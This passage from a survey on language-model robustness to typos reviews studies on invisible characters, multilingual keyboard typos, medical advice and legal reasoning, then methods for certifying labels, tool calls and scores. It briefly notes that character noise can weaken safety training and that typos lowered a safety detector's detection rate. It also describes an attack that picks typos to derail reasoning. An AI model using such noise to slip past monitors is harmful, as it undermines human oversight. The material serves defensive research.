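Average accuracy losses also understate how many answers change, because some wrong answers become right. For the commercial models, more than a quarter of the variance in correctness came from differences between versions of the same question. Some of this is ordinary randomness, since each version ran only once. A certificate requires the same answer to every version, so it depends on whether individual answers change, not on the net loss.

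### How models read garbled text

The most striking support for the first position comes from a much harsher test. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible Unicode characters after every character of a problem to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. With one invisible character after each letter, "the" reaches the model as six tokens, three of them noise.

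With one invisible character inserted after each real one, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%. With three, it still solved 70.6% of the problems. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character after each real one and to 2.2% with three. Adding a long introduction that was irrelevant to the solution did no harm by itself, but it lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy in the one-character test from 57.5% to 22.3%.

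To find out how models manage this, the researchers first gave them text without noise, with one token per character. Qwen3-32B solved 93.0% of the problems, compared with 95.6% normally, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.8% to 69.6%. The larger models can therefore read letter by letter with little loss, and most of the damage comes from the noise.

They then examined what Qwen3-30B wrote when it received noisy problems with its reasoning mode off:

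| What the model wrote before solving the problem | Share of responses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| an accurate clean copy of the problem | 22.4% | 93% |
| a clean copy with errors or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
| no copy | 32.7% | 33% |

Writing out a clean copy seems to help the model, rather than only showing that it has understood. Telling the model to remove the noise first raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and adding an example of how to do so raised it to 78.8%.

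Zhuo and colleagues think the model recovers much of the text's meaning internally before it writes anything, though they describe their evidence from inside the network as a first attempt. The model doesn't seem to clean the text by skipping every second character, since it wrote its copies in whole words or word pieces and solved a third of the problems it never copied.

This noise is regular, and Unicode normalization that removes invisible characters would undo it completely. Ordinary typos are irregular, but they usually leave most of a word intact, and English spelling contains more information than a reader needs. The British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, has about 1.09 million distinct words. According to *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, only 1,372 of them (0.12%) become indistinguishable from another word when their inner letters are scrambled.

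These few words include very common ones, such as "from" and "there", and together they occur about 2.5 million times. When BERT used the rest of the sentence to choose between the possible words, it was right 96.58% of the time. The rest of the sentence was not scrambled, which made the task easier, but BERT still chose wrongly in about 87,000 sentences. Those errors hardly affect the average, but an attacker could look for such sentences.

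### Keyboard typos in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests more realistic typos. Its program, MulTypo, generates them using each language's keyboard layout. It replaces characters with ones from neighbouring keys, inserts extra characters, deletes characters, and swaps adjacent characters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It leaves numbers and the task instructions unchanged. On average, English-speaking judges found 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 sentences with typos not based on the keyboard layout.

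Researchers tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on five tasks. Typos hardly affected the models' judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, but did more damage in mathematics. The Qwen models' average score on school mathematics fell from around 40 to around 27 when 70% of words had typos.

Larger models were not always more robust. With typos in 10% of words, the average score fell by 9.9% for the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model, 5.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest. For the corresponding Qwen models, the losses were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. *LANTERN* (2026) also reports that robustness to typos doesn't necessarily increase with size. Adding more worked examples to the prompt barely changed the gap between clean and misspelled text, because it raised the Gemma and Qwen models' scores on both by about the same amount.

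The losses varied more between languages. The table shows what percentage of its score each family lost when 10% of words had typos. Negative numbers are gains.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% |

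Not every task was available in every language, so some of the differences between languages may come from the tasks used. But both model families lost around 10% or more in Hindi and Bengali, which tests in English would not show.

The kind of typo also makes a large difference. With typos in 70% of words, a Gemma model with four billion parameters scored 38.8% on school mathematics when the typos followed the keyboard layout and 12.0% when they did not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had seen keyboard-based typos in its training data. If so, its tolerance is limited to the mistakes people usually make, and an attacker can get around it by making unusual ones.

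Some languages need a different perturbation set. People usually type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing from a list of characters, so one wrong choice can replace a whole word with another real word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem in Japanese. A limit of one or two character edits would exclude many of these mistakes.

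### Medical and legal questions

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found typos in about 14% of health searches. They tested three models on recognizing emotions in tweets, classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about medical notes. They added typos to 10%, 30% or 50% of the characters, replaced words with others that sound alike, or removed words. Performance fell in 44% of the 270 comparisons and stayed the same or improved in the rest. The models were more robust than the researchers had expected, and typos did less harm than the other two changes.

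In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) compared the advice that GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model gave in response to patients' questions with and without typos. Typos changed the advice on whether patients should manage the problem themselves in about 7% of cases, recommendations for a visit in 3.1%, and recommendations for clinical resources in 0.9%.

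The changes went in both directions, so patients didn't consistently get less care. Of the three measures of reduced care, typos significantly worsened only the one for visits, by 1.9 percentage points. Dramatic language had a larger effect, changing the self-management advice in 12.9% of cases. For a patient, though, a 7% chance that a typo changes the advice may matter more than the small average effect.

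*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that a typo in every second, third or fourth word generally made three models worse at legal reasoning, though unevenly. The sample was small, and more typos didn't always lead to more errors.

### Random typos and chosen ones

None of these tests involves an attacker who searches for the most harmful typo. Zhu and colleagues tested how much a typo's position can matter, using mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. They swapped letters either in the text needed for the solution or in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence. Across four open models, accuracy fell by 21.0 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second. This simple choice of position made a difference of 18.5 points, although some of the harmful swaps may have changed numbers. An attacker could also test which typos reduce accuracy the most.

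Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared chosen and random edits more directly. They used a version of HotFlip to choose replacement tokens that made the text as hard as possible for the model to predict. For each replacement, they also tried a random token at the same position. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more than the random ones in all six models tested (four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen models). However, these edits replaced whole tokens, and a typo can't turn a token into just any other token.

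*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) introduced an attack that aims to make a model's reasoning fail. It adds several typos step by step, selecting those that best steer the model towards replying that it can't answer the question. The commercial models above were tested only on random alterations, so their worst-case accuracy could be much lower than the reported figures.

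Jones and colleagues found that BERT, even after training on random typos, was only 12.2% accurate when typos were chosen to cause errors. Large language models probably do better against such typos, but good results with random typos don't prove that they do.

Attackers also have a reason to use typos, since character noise can sometimes weaken the effect of a model's safety training. Small detectors that monitor a model can also be more fragile than the model. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that ordinary typos lowered the detection rate of one such detector by 12 percentage points, even though the model still interpreted the user's request correctly.

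### What a certificate could guarantee for generated text

A guarantee that a chatbot's whole answer stays the same, the obvious equivalent of a fixed label, is usually too strict. When Chan and colleagues added typos to 5% of the characters in a text, the edit distance between GPT-2's old and new continuations was about half their length. Two differently worded answers can also be equally good.

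*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for attacks on training data. Stability guarantees that the output doesn't change, while validity guarantees only that the output is not in a set of harmful outputs. For typos, a useful certificate could cover a label, a tool call or a score.

A program can extract a label from the model's answer, such as "yes", "no" or the final number, and ignore the wording. The model and the program together form a classifier. Random deletion can certify this classifier even if the model chooses its words at random, because the proof uses only the probability of each label for a given shortened text. Even if the number of possible answers is unlimited, the runner-up can get at most the votes that the winner doesn't. At a 90% deletion rate, the winning answer therefore needs more than 60% of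 the votes to be safe from one replaced word.

The model has to answer from a tenth of the words, which may be enough to recognize spam but not to solve a mathematics problem.

Many systems let a model call other programs, for example to send a payment. A certificate could guarantee that typos don't change which program the model calls or what information it sends. *Textraction* (2026), a system that separates sounds according to written instructions, shows how typos can reverse an instruction's effect. When every instruction word had a typo, 12.9% of its extraction outputs switched to the opposite sound, because words like "keep" and "remove" had become unclear.

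But some edits should change the call. "Pay account 1234" and "pay account 1235" are one edit apart, and a certificate that covered this edit would guarantee the same payment for both. The perturbation set therefore has to exclude edits to account numbers and amounts, which A3T's specification language allows.

When a system makes a series of calls to a language model, each call needs a stricter certificate. If each of ten calls has a certificate with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could be as high as 50%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, each certificate needs 99.5% confidence. Each call's output also has to be exactly the same as it was without the typos, or the next call may start from different information.

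**A bounded change in a score.** A model may rate a message from 0 to 1, for example for the risk of fraud. Averaging its ratings over randomly shortened copies limits how much an edit can change the result. Let p be the deletion rate. For two texts that differ by r word substitutions, the argument from the section on random deletion gives

|average rating of x − average rating of x′| ≤ 1 − pʳ

At a 90% deletion rate, one replaced word can change the average by at most 0.10, and two by at most 0.19. The limit for any single character edit is also 0.19, because an edit that involves a space can change two words. These limits hold for every text without a separate certificate for each, but they apply to the exact average. An estimate from 1,000 copies is within about 0.043 of that average at 95% confidence. A rating of 0.95 would therefore stay above 0.7 after any one character edit, if the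 model can still give useful ratings when it sees so little of the message.

### The cost in model calls

Four of the methods in earlier sections can treat a large model as a black box:

| Method | Runs of the model | Edits covered | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalization | 1 | invisible characters, listed look-alikes | no protection against ordinary typos |
| Robust encodings | fewer than 9 for most short texts | one typo per word, not in the first or last letter | the model must learn to read merged words |
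| Exhaustive check | about 23,800 for 240 characters | any one character edit | too slow for long prompts |
| Random deletion | 5,000 | a few edits, depending on the vote | the model sees only a small part of the text |

Normalization is the only one of these already practical for free text. The model has the same chance of producing any given answer to two prompts with the same standard form. Robust encodings give the same guarantee when a text has only one possible encoding. But a chatbot that received "my at was about" instead of "my aunt was abrupt" would need retraining, and it could no longer quote the user's words correctly.

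An exhaustive check can be practical for short commands. A 40-character command over an alphabet of 50 has about 4,000 versions within one edit, which is fewer than the 5,000 runs for random deletion. The check also works on the full text and can compare whole answers or tool calls. A decoder-only model can reuse its work on a shared beginning, so it has to process long fixed instructions only once. The result is a proof only if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, which commercial services don't always ensure. Checking every single edit to a 2,000-character prompt would take about 198,000 runs, and checking two edits would take too many runs even for the 40-character command.

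Random deletion shortens the prompt but not the answer. If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning each time, 5,000 runs produce 2.5 million tokens for one certified label. Turning off the reasoning would eliminate most of these tokens, though the answers might be worse.

Compressed models would also reduce the cost. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) studies quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. The study tested a Llama model with eight billion parameters on general-knowledge questions altered in 15 ways, nine of which changed characters. Storing the parameters with 4 bits each did not make the model less accurate on altered questions, so an operator could probably run the vote on a compressed model without making typos more harmful.

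Researchers have tried some related methods on large language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that randomly deletes tokens to certify against text added to a prompt. Its guarantees can be very large for text added at the end, but they don't cover ordinary typos. Another method randomly alters characters, which resembles typos more closely, but it doesn't give a certificate for each input.

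*CluCERT* makes fewer model calls by taking replacement words from a synonym dictionary instead of generating them with the model. It first removes words it classifies as irrelevant, and its certificate applies to the remaining text. A typo in the user's input could change which words are removed, so the certificate doesn't automatically cover such typos.

Interval bounds, ARC and Lipschitz bounds would need far fewer runs, but no one has yet made them work for typos on a full-size language model. An operator who needs a guarantee today could instead certify a small classifier that decides which messages reach the large model or which tool calls need a person's approval. Certifying a classifier the size of RoBERTa with random deletion takes a few seconds per text. The guarantee would cover the classifier's decision, but not what the large model writes afterwards.
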